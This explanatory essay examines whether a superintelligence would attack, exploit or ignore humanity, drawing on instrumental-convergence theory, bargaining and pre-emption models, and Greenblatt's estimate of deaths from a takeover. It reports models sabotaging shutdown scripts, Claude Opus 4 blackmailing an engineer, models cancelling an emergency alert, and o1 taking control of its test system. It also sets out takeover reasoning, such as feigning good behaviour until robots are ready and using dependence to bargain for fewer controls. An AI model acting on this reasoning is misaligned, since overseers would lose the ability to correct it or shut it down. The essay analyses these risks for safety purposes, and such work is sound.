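Factories had about 4.7 million industrial robots at the end of 2024, according to the International Federation of Robotics. Most of them repeat a few movements in a place that engineers designed around them. Such places can be highly automated. The Japanese company Fanuc has run some of its factories, where robots make parts for other robots, unattended for up to 30 days at a time. People still deliver the materials and fix whatever breaks.

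Repair work is much harder to automate because each fault is different and may be in a cramped or damaged place. Humanoid robots could in principle use the same tools and stairs as human workers, but they have mostly done simple jobs. In 2025 robots made by the American company Figure loaded over 90,000 metal parts at a BMW car plant in South Carolina. They did only this one task, and their forearms often failed and people had to repair them.

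As of December 2026, nobody has demonstrated robots that can run a power grid or a chip factory without people. Clark reports that Patel expects robots to take over much of the chip supply chain at some point. A superintelligence could speed this up by designing better robots and the software to control them. It would still need people to build the first factories, but it might not have to force them, because companies would build robots that made money.

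### Waiting, keeping workers or becoming indispensable

A machine that wanted to get rid of humans would therefore have good reason to wait until robots could replace them. Waiting would be risky, because people might discover its plans or build a rival AI. The machine would also have to behave well for years while people tested it and replaced it with newer models. If it thought people were about to shut it down, it might act before robots were ready, even at the risk of failing later.

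It could instead keep people working, and most of them would not need to know they were working for it. If they did find out, the machine might have to threaten them, and power station workers, for example, would know how to shut the station down. The German occupiers of the Netherlands depended on Dutch railway staff, who ran trains for them for four years before about 30,000 went on strike in September 1944. The Germans kept military trains moving by bringing in their own crews, which a machine without robots could not do.

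People's reliance on the machine could make it harder to shut down. If AI systems ran hospitals, payrolls and power grids, a shutdown would hurt the people who ordered it, since they and the machine would depend on each other. The machine could then bargain for more computing power or fewer controls, and the workers who kept it running would have reason to agree.

The dependence argument is therefore a good reply to stories in which a superintelligence kills everyone soon after it escapes, because a machine that did so in 2026 would lose nearly all its hardware. But it is a weak reply to permanent disempowerment, because humans would stay alive and keep working. The machine's power over them would depend partly on whether they could still do without it. A hospital or grid operator whose staff regularly practised working without AI could survive a shutdown much more easily than one whose staff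 had lost those skills.

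## Would judging humans a threat settle their fate?

A machine that relied on people to run its power stations would have a reason to keep them alive, but those people could also cut off its power. In some versions of the argument, that danger is decisive, and a superintelligence would get rid of humans once it concluded that they might stop it. Totschnig (2023), in *War or Peace Between Humanity and Artificial Intelligence*, complains that most writers on AI risk worry about a machine that carries out its assigned goal in a harmful way and neglect one that deliberately attacks people because it sees them as a threat to its existence.

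A superintelligence that judged humans a threat would probably be right. People could switch it off, retrain it to have different goals, or build a rival. A rival might be the greatest danger to it, because the rival could match its abilities. *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would want to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none. People who had built one superintelligence could presumably build another, so they would remain a threat even if they promised never to switch the first one off.

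But correctly judging someone a threat doesn't always lead to an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union regarded each other as mortal threats for four decades, and neither launched its missiles at the other. A superintelligence would attack in self-defence only if it had some reason to protect itself and attacking looked better than its other options.

### Survival as an instrumental goal

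Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, among other things, unless their designers explicitly counteract the tendency. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, gave a simple example. A machine whose goal is to play good chess can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. He writes that some members of his audiences objected angrily to this idea.

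Bostrom (2012) made the claim more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will*, writing that a machine with a goal for the future would care about survival "to some degree" under a fairly wide range of conditions. He also noted that software can copy itself, so the survival of any one copy may matter little. A machine might accept deletion if a successor with the same goal carried on the work, but resist retraining that kept it running and changed its goal.

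Bostrom gives the example of a machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations it would have a reason to remove threats to itself and its goals, and he adds in a footnote that humans might be such threats. But he says it would destroy people if it expected to calculate more digits that way than by continuing to cooperate with them. So even on his account, judging humans a threat would not be enough by itself to make the machine destroy them.

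### LeCun, Gallow and Thorstad

Yann LeCun has long argued that people wrongly attribute their own instincts to machines. In a 2019 article with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, he wrote that evolution gave humans a drive to survive and dominate, and that AI never went through that process. But Omohundro's chess player doesn't need such an instinct to have a reason to protect itself. Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. LeCun replied to Russell that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine such an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that engineers would correct mistakes as they found them. That may be true of most mistakes, but engineers would have to notice the serious ones in time.

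In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test whether survival is useful for most goals. He imagined a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asked which choices they would favour. In a single decision between two actions, the desires are equally likely to favour either, because for every set of desires that makes staying on the better choice, an equally likely mirror-image set makes switching off better.

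A series of decisions is different. Suppose the machine can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and choose among four others on later days. Each of the five prizes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a one-in-five chance that it will stop today. Gallow therefore found a bias toward choices that allow more choices later. He shows that this is not a bias toward survival, even though a shutdown ends all choices. In one of his examples, the machine can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if it survives it gets the same choice again. A machine with random desires is more likely to play roulette, because that can lead to more choices.

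Gallow also found a bias toward actions with more predictable results and, in many decisions, a bias toward keeping one's present desires. A machine with the second bias might resist a shutdown if people meant to change its goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes even this, on the grounds that a machine that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has.

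Gallow's result is a strong objection to the idea that a survival goal follows from intelligence alone. It is less reassuring about the machines companies are building, because companies don't choose the machines' goals at random. They train agents to finish long tasks, and staying on is useful to an agent with an unfinished task.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals, but doubts that intelligent machines would therefore pursue it, especially far enough to disempower humanity. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine with several goals might refuse to attack humans for a similar reason.

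Some researchers have tried to close this gap with mathematics. In the best-known result, published in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues represent a machine's situation as a set of states, each with a reward. Shutdown is a state that the machine can never leave. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, the highest usually lands on a state that the machine can reach only by staying on. With four such states and one shutdown state, shutdown gets the top reward in a fifth of the shuffles. Turner and colleagues conclude that under most reward schemes, the machine does best by avoiding shutdown.

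Thorstad answers with a thought experiment called Dreamland, a huge collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the machine can enter but never leave. By the same method of counting, most shuffles would send the machine into Dreamland. If the theorem predicted how machines behave, engineers could make them safe by offering them a Dreamland. But a clever machine might treat all those states as much the same and ignore them. In that case, counting states doesn't predict behaviour, and the theorem gives little reason to expect resistance to shutdown. He adds that there are many ways to harm an old lady crossing the road and only one way to help her across, but this doesn't make him likely to harm her.

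This is a convincing objection to the theorem. Thorstad is less convincing when he argues that language models understand morality too well to pursue a goal however much harm it does. His evidence is that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, refused for the right reasons when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it will do as an agent, and tests of how models respond to an actual shutdown have been less reassuring.

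### Experiments on models that face shutdown

In May 2025, Palisade Research ran the best-known experiment on whether AI models resist being shut down. It gave models a series of simple maths problems to solve on a computer, and told them at the start to allow a shutdown if one came. Partway through, it warned them that asking for the next problem would shut the computer down. Palisade then recorded whether each model allowed the shutdown or sabotaged it and kept working.

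In a Palisade test that instructed models to allow themselves to be shut down, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, its codex-mini in 12 and its o4-mini in one, according to TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts*. The Claude, Gemini and Grok models tested never did, but a model that sabotages shutdowns 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without doing so. When Palisade removed the instruction, o3's count rose to 79. Claude's rose to three and Gemini's to nine, Futurism reports.

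*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials testing whether 13 models would allow a shutdown. Several of the leading models of 2025, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged it. The rates depended heavily on how clearly the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown. Models obeyed less often when this instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, even though these normally take priority over a user's. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* puts Grok 4's sabotage rate at 92.6% in the basic version of the experiment, 72% with a more explicit instruction and 97% with that instruction in the system prompt.

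Researchers have not settled on an explanation for this behaviour. The models may have been following Omohundro's reasoning, since they had problems left to solve and could not solve them after a shutdown. Palisade suspects the training method. Developers train such models on maths and programming problems, and may accidentally reward them more for getting around obstacles than for obeying instructions. A model trained that way might treat a shutdown like any other obstacle, without any plan to survive.

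The models may also have been confused, because they were told both to finish the problems and to let the computer shut down. Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, which summarises an article by the psychologist Peter Marshall, describes an experiment in which resistance disappeared once researchers explained that the shutdown took priority. But in a much larger experiment, some resistance remained even after such an explanation, so confusion can't be the only cause.

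Imitation is another possibility. A reader who commented on Palisade's post *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* noted that writing about AI systems that refuse to shut down has become much more common, so newer models may have learned the behaviour from it. This explanation fits a later finding, reported in TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn*, that models resisted more often when Palisade told them they would never run again. A model that cared only about the maths problems would have no reason to resist more, since shutdown would leave them unfinished either way. But the finding also fits a concern with survival itself, and the experiments can't distinguish between the two explanations.

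In other tests, a particular person was the threat. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 play an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails suggesting that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. News Ghana reports that the model threatened to expose the affair in about 84% of runs. In a more extreme simulation, an executive was trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, and the model could cancel the emergency alert. The models tested cancelled it about 60% of the time on average, and one reasoned that the executive would then be unable to switch the model off.

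These are the closest experiments to pre-emption against humans, and they show that a model's knowledge of right and wrong does not reliably restrain it. But the researchers designed the scenarios so that harming somebody was almost the model's only way to avoid replacement. A real system would usually have other options, such as asking its operators to reconsider.

IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) describes what a newer model, used internally at OpenAI, did when it had such options. While working as a researcher's assistant, the model learned from a conversation on Slack, a workplace messaging service, that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart but instead saved notes for a handover, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing password-like key. After receiving the key, it moved itself to the new system. Marcus Williams,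 a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this did not amount to misalignment, but that a model that considers and prepares for shutdowns could make other incidents worse.

As far as anyone knows, nobody programmed these models to protect themselves, so LeCun was wrong if he meant that such behaviour appears only when engineers build it in. The evidence better supports his view that engineers can correct it. One plain sentence cut o3's sabotage from 79 runs to 7, though a 7% rate would still be far too high for a superintelligence.

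### The off-switch game

A more ambitious solution is to design a machine that has no reason to resist being switched off. Earlier researchers tried to adjust a machine's goal so that it would accept a shutdown, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a machine that tries to do what a human wants but isn't certain what that is, so the human's decision to switch it off gives it useful information.

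The machine in the game has three options. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the machine thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the action is worth +10 to the human and a 0.4 chance that it is worth −10. Its options then have these expected values:

- **Acting without asking:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- **Switching itself off:** 0.
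- **Deferring to a human who never makes mistakes:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human allows the action only when it is good.

The machine does best by deferring to the human. It has an incentive to let the human keep the off switch, because the switch protects them both from the machine's mistakes.

Real people make mistakes, so suppose the human chooses wrongly at a rate *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e*, or 6 − 10*e*. Acting without asking is still worth 2, so it is the better option when *e* exceeds 0.4.

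That limit equals the machine's own chance of being wrong. If it were 90% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 8 and deferring 9 − 10*e*, so it would stop deferring if the human erred more than 10% of the time. With these payoffs, the machine defers only to people who are less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch.

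A superintelligence might consider all humans as unreliable as toddlers. If it were 99% sure of its plan, it would defer only to people who made mistakes less than 1% of the time. Designers could make the machine less certain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a machine that is too uncertain isn't much use, because it has to ask about everything. The machine has somewhat more reason to defer if people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume in part of their analysis. For example, someone who misjudges small requests may still recognise that a plan would kill millions.

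The game also assumes that the machine wants what the human wants. If a machine wanted only to calculate pi, a human's decision to switch it off would give it no information about how to get more digits. The off-switch game is therefore a proposal for building a machine that would not see its overseers as a threat. It can't be used to predict what a machine with conflicting goals would do.

### When an attack would pay

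A simple model can help with that question. Let complete success be worth 1 to the machine and defeat be worth 0. Success need not mean killing everyone, which RAND's researchers thought would be very hard, because taking control would be enough to remove the threat. The model has three other quantities:

- *p* is the chance that an attack succeeds.
- *q* is the chance that people shut the machine down if it waits.
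- *c* is the value to the machine of coexisting with people, between 0 and 1.

An attack is worth *p* on average. Waiting is worth (1 − *q*)*c*, because the machine gets the benefits of coexistence only if nobody shuts it down. It therefore pays to attack when

*p* > (1 − *q*)*c*.

Suppose that an attack has a 60% chance of success and that coexistence is worth 0.8. If there were no chance of a shutdown, the machine would wait, because 0.8 is more than 0.6. Attacking becomes the better option once the chance of a shutdown exceeds 25%. The threshold changes a great deal with the machine's chance of winning:

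| Chance that an attack succeeds | Chance of shutdown above which attacking pays, if coexistence is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 94% |
| 20% | 75% |
| 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 90% | It pays even with no chance of shutdown |

Judging humans a threat means judging that *q* is high, but whether the machine attacks also depends on the other two quantities. A machine that was almost certain to win would attack even harmless people if it preferred having everything to sharing. A machine with no chance of winning would gain nothing by attacking, however threatened it was. With a very small chance, it would attack only if a shutdown were almost certain, since it would then have little to lose. The threat judgement changes the decision only when the chance of winning is between zero and near certainty.

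The value a machine places on coexistence matters just as much. If that value rose from 0.8 to 0.95, a machine with a 60% chance of winning would attack only if the chance of a shutdown exceeded 37%. If it fell to 0.5, the same machine would attack even with no chance of a shutdown. A machine might value coexistence because people were useful to it or because it cared about them.

The model assumes that the machine is a single agent that knows the odds, and it gives no value to partial victories. It also treats every shutdown as a complete loss, although Bostrom's point about successors suggests that some machines would not mind being replaced. It lets the machine only attack or wait, but a machine could also hide copies of itself, bargain, or persuade people to leave it running. Hidden copies would lower *q* and make an attack less urgent, but they might also raise *p*, and nobody knows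 the real values for any machine.

The model's most serious omission is time. Suppose the machine's chance of winning will rise from 60% to 90% over the next year because robots are improving, and there is a 20% chance that people will shut it down during that year. Attacking now is worth 0.6, and permanent coexistence is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Waiting a year and then attacking is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The machine would do best to behave well for a year and then attack, so people could infer very little about its intentions from its good behaviour.

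### How fear can cause an attack

The chance of a shutdown also depends on how afraid people are. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fear that the other is about to shoot, and each becomes more likely to shoot because the other is afraid. Schelling was writing about nuclear war, in which a country might attack only because it expected to be attacked.

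A superintelligence and its operators could get into the same position. Suppose the machine in the example believes there is a 20% chance that people will shut it down, so it waits. Its operators then notice something suspicious and prepare for a shutdown, which raises the chance to 30%. That is above the 25% threshold, so their preparations have given the machine a reason to attack.

People may still have reason to prepare. If the same preparations cut the machine's chance of winning from 60% to 40%, the threshold would rise to 50% and the machine would still do better to wait. The safest precautions therefore make an attack less likely to succeed without making a well-behaved machine more likely to be shut down. Examples include weapons that no network can reach and manual controls for power grids. Operators could also promise to leave the machine running as long as it behaved. But AI companies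 regularly retire old models when they release new ones, so the machine would have good reason to doubt the promise.

Shulman (2010) argued in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that a machine that might lose a conflict is less dangerous than Omohundro's reasoning suggests. Its attack is less likely to succeed, so it is also less likely to attack. He suggested that if developers couldn't make AI reliably safe, they could at least give it goals that people could satisfy with few resources. A machine that wanted one data centre and got it would have little to gain from conquering the world. Shulman also suggested that people credibly commit to narrowing the gap between what the machine would get by cooperating and what it would get by attacking successfully.

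### Why the two sides might fail to make a deal

Even enemies usually have something to gain from a deal, because war harms both. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this idea using a model that political scientists developed to explain wars between states. Suppose a machine and humanity dispute resources worth 100, the machine has a 60% chance of winning a war, and war would inflict losses worth 10 on each side. The machine can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and humans can expect 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives the machine between 50 and 70, and humans the rest, is better for both sides than war.

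Goldstein argues that such deals are especially likely to fail between humans and AI. One reason is poor information. If people thought the machine had only a 20% chance of winning, they would expect 70 from a war and would offer the machine at most 30, which it would refuse. People already struggle to measure what AI systems can do or to understand how they work, and the two sides may draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

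The other reason is that neither side can be sure the other will keep its word. Suppose everyone expects the machine's chance of winning to rise to 90% next year. It could then expect 80 from a war, so people would have to accept 20 or less. They can expect 30 by fighting now, so they have a reason to attack first unless the machine can commit itself to today's terms. There is therefore a danger that either side will strike first, and rapid progress in AI increases it.

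Goldstein recommends measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how fast they improve, making AI systems more like humans, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions. Bostrom noted that a machine could also make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change. This would solve the problem of trust if people could read a machine's goals from its weights, but nobody can yet do that reliably.

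Goldstein's paper is about AI with broadly human abilities. The bargaining model would still apply to a much stronger machine, but the results would be worse for people. If the machine had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 1 of the 100 units at stake by fighting, it would refuse any deal that gave it less than 98.

### Legal rights as a route to peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose using the law to make peace more attractive. They would give AI systems some of the economic rights that companies already have, such as the rights to own property and make contracts that courts enforce. The proposal aims to protect humans and does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or can suffer.

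They start from a situation in which AI has no rights and people can switch it off or take whatever it produces. *Beyond Control*, an essay in support of the proposal, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off at peace. For example, each side might get 3 if both are peaceful and 1 if both attack, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 4 and the opponent gets 0. Attacking then gives a side 4 instead of 3 if the other is peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if the other attacks.

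If AIs had economic rights, they could trade with humans. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5, a side that expected the other to stay peaceful would do better to stay peaceful than to attack. Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from trade far exceed those from war, and that many small transactions over a long period would give both sides a reason to keep trading.

However, trade would not remove the danger Schelling described. A side that expected an attack would still get 1 by attacking and 0 by staying peaceful, so fear could start a war neither side wanted. Trade has failed to prevent such wars between countries. Britain and Germany were among each other's largest trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

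Rights would also make AI systems more powerful. A machine that could legally own property could open a bank account without a front company or a stolen identity, and it could buy computers and robots openly. In the pre-emption model, rights would therefore raise the machine's chance of winning an attack as well as the value of coexistence. If the value of coexistence rose from 0.8 to 0.95 but the chance of winning rose from 60% to 90%, the chance of shutdown needed to make an attack worthwhile would fall from 25% to about 5%. AI systems that outperformed people at most work might also end up owning most of the economy, which could disempower humanity legally and peacefully.

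The rights would also be hard to enforce, because courts can protect a weak party from a strong one only while the state is stronger than both. People could repeal the rights once they found them inconvenient, and a superintelligence could ignore the courts once it no longer feared them. Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog* describes a formal model that predicts rational agents will trade only as long as they gain more from it than from taking what they want by force.

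The proposal is therefore more promising for AI systems that are roughly as capable as people and still need customers, suppliers and courts than for a superintelligence. It could help before a superintelligence exists if it gave weaker systems a reason to cooperate with people instead of hiding from them. It would also need rules for copying. If each copy of a model could own property and take part in democratic institutions, as Goldstein suggests AI systems might, a model could gain wealth and votes by copying itself.

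## Would it ignore humanity instead?

According to the indifference argument, a superintelligence would have no reason to harm humans and would ignore them. Some people who make this argument say that humans would be too weak to matter, or that the machine would leave for space. Others say that it would give up almost nothing by sparing people, or that it would find them useful.

Many people fear superintelligence because they expect it to be indifferent to humanity. Amadori and colleagues quote a 2015 blog post by Sam Altman, written before he helped to found OpenAI. He thought a superintelligence probably wouldn't care much about people either way, but would wipe them out while pursuing some other goal.

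### Too weak to matter

If a superintelligence were as far above humans as humans are above ants, it might mostly leave people alone, as people do with ants. But builders digging the foundations of a house destroy any ant nests on the site, without malice and usually without looking. Gregory Stock, in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his 2026 book, asks how much anyone worries about destroying a hornet nest. Stock, a biophysicist, doesn't believe the predictions of doom, but he finds it plausible that a superintelligence could dispose of people just as inadvertently.

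Unlike ants, humans can also build a rival superintelligence. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an OpenAI model that escapes into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothers nobody. OpenAI would call that model a failure and build another. A machine whose only goal was to be left alone would therefore have to account for what people built next, so it couldn't ignore them completely.

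It would not have to kill them, though. In a reply to Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could use less than a trillionth of its resources to cut the chance of serious trouble from humans to less than one in a billion. It might, for example, take over the chip factories and watch the few companies able to train large models. Because humans would be so weak, a machine would have less reason to exterminate them. It would also have no reason to leave them in charge, so they would survive but lose their say over the future.

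### Leaving for space

Stock argues that humans and machines have no reason to compete for the same places. Humans live in a thin, wet layer on the Earth's surface, while AI does best in a cold vacuum and has no use for water. Space also offers much more solar energy. The Sun gives off about 2.2 billion times as much light as reaches Earth, and solar panels in the right orbit avoid night and clouds.

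A vacuum is less convenient for computers than Stock suggests, because they can get rid of heat there only by radiating it. A panel at 27°C radiates about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators. A superintelligence could presumably build them, but it would have to start with the factories, power stations and launch sites on Earth.

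Soares thinks a superintelligence would first use what was nearby, including living things. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he estimates from memory that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on it. That is about right for land on average, but by a rough calculation, all the plants and animals on Earth contain only about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in little more than a day. A machine would burn the forests for fuel only if it were in a great hurry. Soares suggests it might be, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, and an earlier start would let it get to more of them.

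A machine that left Earth might also stay nearby. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and that the next star is 4.25 light years away. A machine looking for energy and material would have good reason to build around the Sun, where its solar collectors could block sunlight from reaching Earth. Because software can copy itself, the machine could also expand into space while remaining on Earth. People would be safe only if the machine wanted Earth's resources so little that it left them alone even while using everything else.

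### The price of Earth's sunlight

A more careful version of the argument accepts that the machine might use the whole Solar System and says that it could easily make an exception for Earth. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors, known as a Dyson sphere, and leaves a gap so that Earth still gets its light. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*, and Earth blocks a disc of its own radius, *r*. The share that Earth receives is

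π*r*² / 4π*d*² = *r*² / 4*d*².

With *r* at 6,371 kilometres and *d* at 149.6 million kilometres, this comes to about 4.5 parts in 10 billion. A machine that spared Earth's sunlight would give up that fraction of the Sun's output.

Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence would need a motive to spare humanity, even if doing so took only a tiny share of its resources. He gives the example of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, but Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it, because he would have to want to. Even if he gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion payments, and there are far more possible uses for the money than that.

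If a machine did want to keep people alive, it could do so with relatively little energy, whatever the size of the Solar System. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Growing their food takes much more, because plants turn little of the light they receive into anything people can eat.

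The machine could also lose more sunlight than the usual figure, which assumes that the collectors would move aside as Earth went round the Sun. If it instead left a permanent gap along the whole of Earth's orbit, it would lose *r*/*d* of the Sun's output, or about 43 parts in a million. That is over 90,000 times the usual figure, though still a tiny share. With either design, the machine would have to keep stray collectors out of the gap for as long as people lived on Earth.

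Yudkowsky's reply answers the argument that a superintelligence would spare humanity just because doing so would take few of its resources. But he assumes that some superintelligence would want all the sunlight instead of stopping at a few gigawatts. His evidence is a 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and steal a secret. Because of a fault in the test, the program had not started. The model searched the network, found a second fault that gave it control of the system running the test, and started a new copy of the program with a command that printed the secret. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep training models to overcome obstacles like this, because persistent models solve harder problems and make more money.

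This is good evidence of persistence but weak evidence of a desire for unlimited resources, because the model was pursuing a goal it could finish. Yudkowsky has a better argument for cases in which several superintelligences exist. Earth could lose its sunlight if even one of them wanted all the Sun's energy and the others didn't stop it. He adds that a superintelligence that limits its own effort might build a servant that doesn't.

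### Would slight kindness be enough?

Christiano agrees that a completely indifferent machine would have no reason to spare anyone, but he doubts that a superintelligence would be that indifferent. Sparing people would take so few of its resources that even a tiny preference for doing so could be enough to make it spare them.

Humans are the only highly intelligent minds that anyone has observed, and they care a little about what weaker creatures want. Christiano thinks they would collectively give well over a millionth of their resources to satisfying those wants. A machine would need to give far less to spare humanity. AI models learn by imitating people, who are often kind, and developers reward the models for behaving considerately. Christiano also sees little in training that would remove a very small amount of kindness, since that amount would hardly ever affect a model's performance.

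Human treatment of nature offers only limited comfort. The world spends over $100 billion a year on protecting nature, about a thousandth of its income and a thousand times Christiano's minimum. Wild species are still declining, because protecting them often means giving up land that people want more. A little kindness saves the weak only when it outweighs the desire for what must be given up to save them. Christiano's case therefore depends as much on sparing people requiring very little sacrifice as on the machine's character.

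Soares raises a different objection, that a machine could care about people in many ways that would do them no good. It might grant their wishes so literally that only the most careful survived, or it might prefer to improve people into something else. Soares suspects that humans who could afford to satisfy the wishes of every fish would rather spend the money turning fish into creatures capable of friendship. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Amadori and colleagues cite, ends with a machine keeping engineered creatures that are to humans "what corgis are to wolves" and that sit in offices all day approving of what it does.

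In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time is not necessarily 95% nice, because it may have quite different reasons for acting that way.

Christiano's hopeful conclusion depends on a machine's slight kindness being directed at the people who exist and at what they want, while Soares has to assume that nearly every form of slight kindness would be directed elsewhere. Christiano has the better argument against near-certain death, since models trained on human writing pick up many human concerns, and nobody has shown that concern for existing people would vanish entirely. But he concedes that a slight preference against human survival would be just as decisive. He has estimated about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions. In his *Personal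 statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment.

### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research uses these considerations to estimate how many people would die if AI systems acting against their developers' intentions had seized effectively all power. He estimates that about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that there is a 25% chance of extinction. He also counts people as dead if they are altered so drastically, without their consent, that they become someone else.

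He considers three causes of death:

- **Industrial expansion.** The machines might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere as they built. He puts the chance that this kills a large share of humanity at 25%, including a 15% chance of extinction.
- **The takeover itself.** Killing people might help the machines to win or to keep power. If industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction.
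- **A wish to kill people or change them.** He gives this an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

He rounds the total chance of extinction to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

Most of Greenblatt's optimism comes from his treatment of industrial expansion. He thinks that keeping people alive would probably delay the machines' growth by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control. He sees about an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to do it, perhaps because they care about people or expect somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, to reward them. He then allows a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, which leaves about a 70% chance that the motive exists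 and is strong enough. He reaches his final figure after small adjustments for machines that care much more or don't want to expand quickly.

A slight motive to protect people might not be enough to save them. The machines might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them. They might be racing one another, so that any machine that stopped to protect people fell behind. Or they might never get around to such a low priority, just as people rarely carry out their least important plans. Greenblatt notes that impatience would also make a takeover less likely, because an impatient machine would be more willing to accept a deal now. Even a machine that did act on the motive could keep people alive in a shelter while it destroyed the rest of the living world.

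One reader of the notes put the chance that the machines would care even slightly at no more than 10 to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15%, and changing nothing else in the calculation, lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from about 70% to 12%. Industrial expansion would then kill a large share of humanity in nearly nine out of ten takeovers. The result depends mostly on a guess about the motives of machines that don't exist, and Greenblatt himself calls the notes "low-effort" and very speculative. The notes are more useful for showing where people disagree than for predicting how many would die.

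### Useful people and useless ants

A machine might also leave people alone because it gained from their work. The usual objection is that humans don't trade with ants. *We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that this is because people can't explain the job or the pay to them. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes or chasing pests off crops. Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 of sugar a day. AI can already talk to people, so it wouldn't face the same obstacle.

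Grace admits that the comparison is too favorable to humans in another respect. Ants can do things that people can't, whereas a superintelligence with good robots might eventually do everything that people can. Economists reply that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, a principle called comparative advantage.

Suppose that in a day a person can write one report or fix ten pipes, and a machine with a robot can write 1,000 reports or fix 1,000 pipes. The machine gives up one report for every pipe it fixes, while the person gives up only a tenth of a report. If the machine gives the person five reports in exchange for fixing ten pipes, it saves enough time to write ten reports, so it gains five. The person ends the day with five reports instead of the one they could have written.

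The same example shows how low pay can fall. The machine would never give more than ten reports for the ten pipes, since it would lose only ten reports by doing the job itself. If machines write so many reports that each sells for one cent, the person can't earn more than ten cents a day. The World Bank counts people who live on less than $3 a day as extremely poor. The person still gains from the trade but can't buy enough food to survive. Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage* notes that comparative advantage also doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gains.

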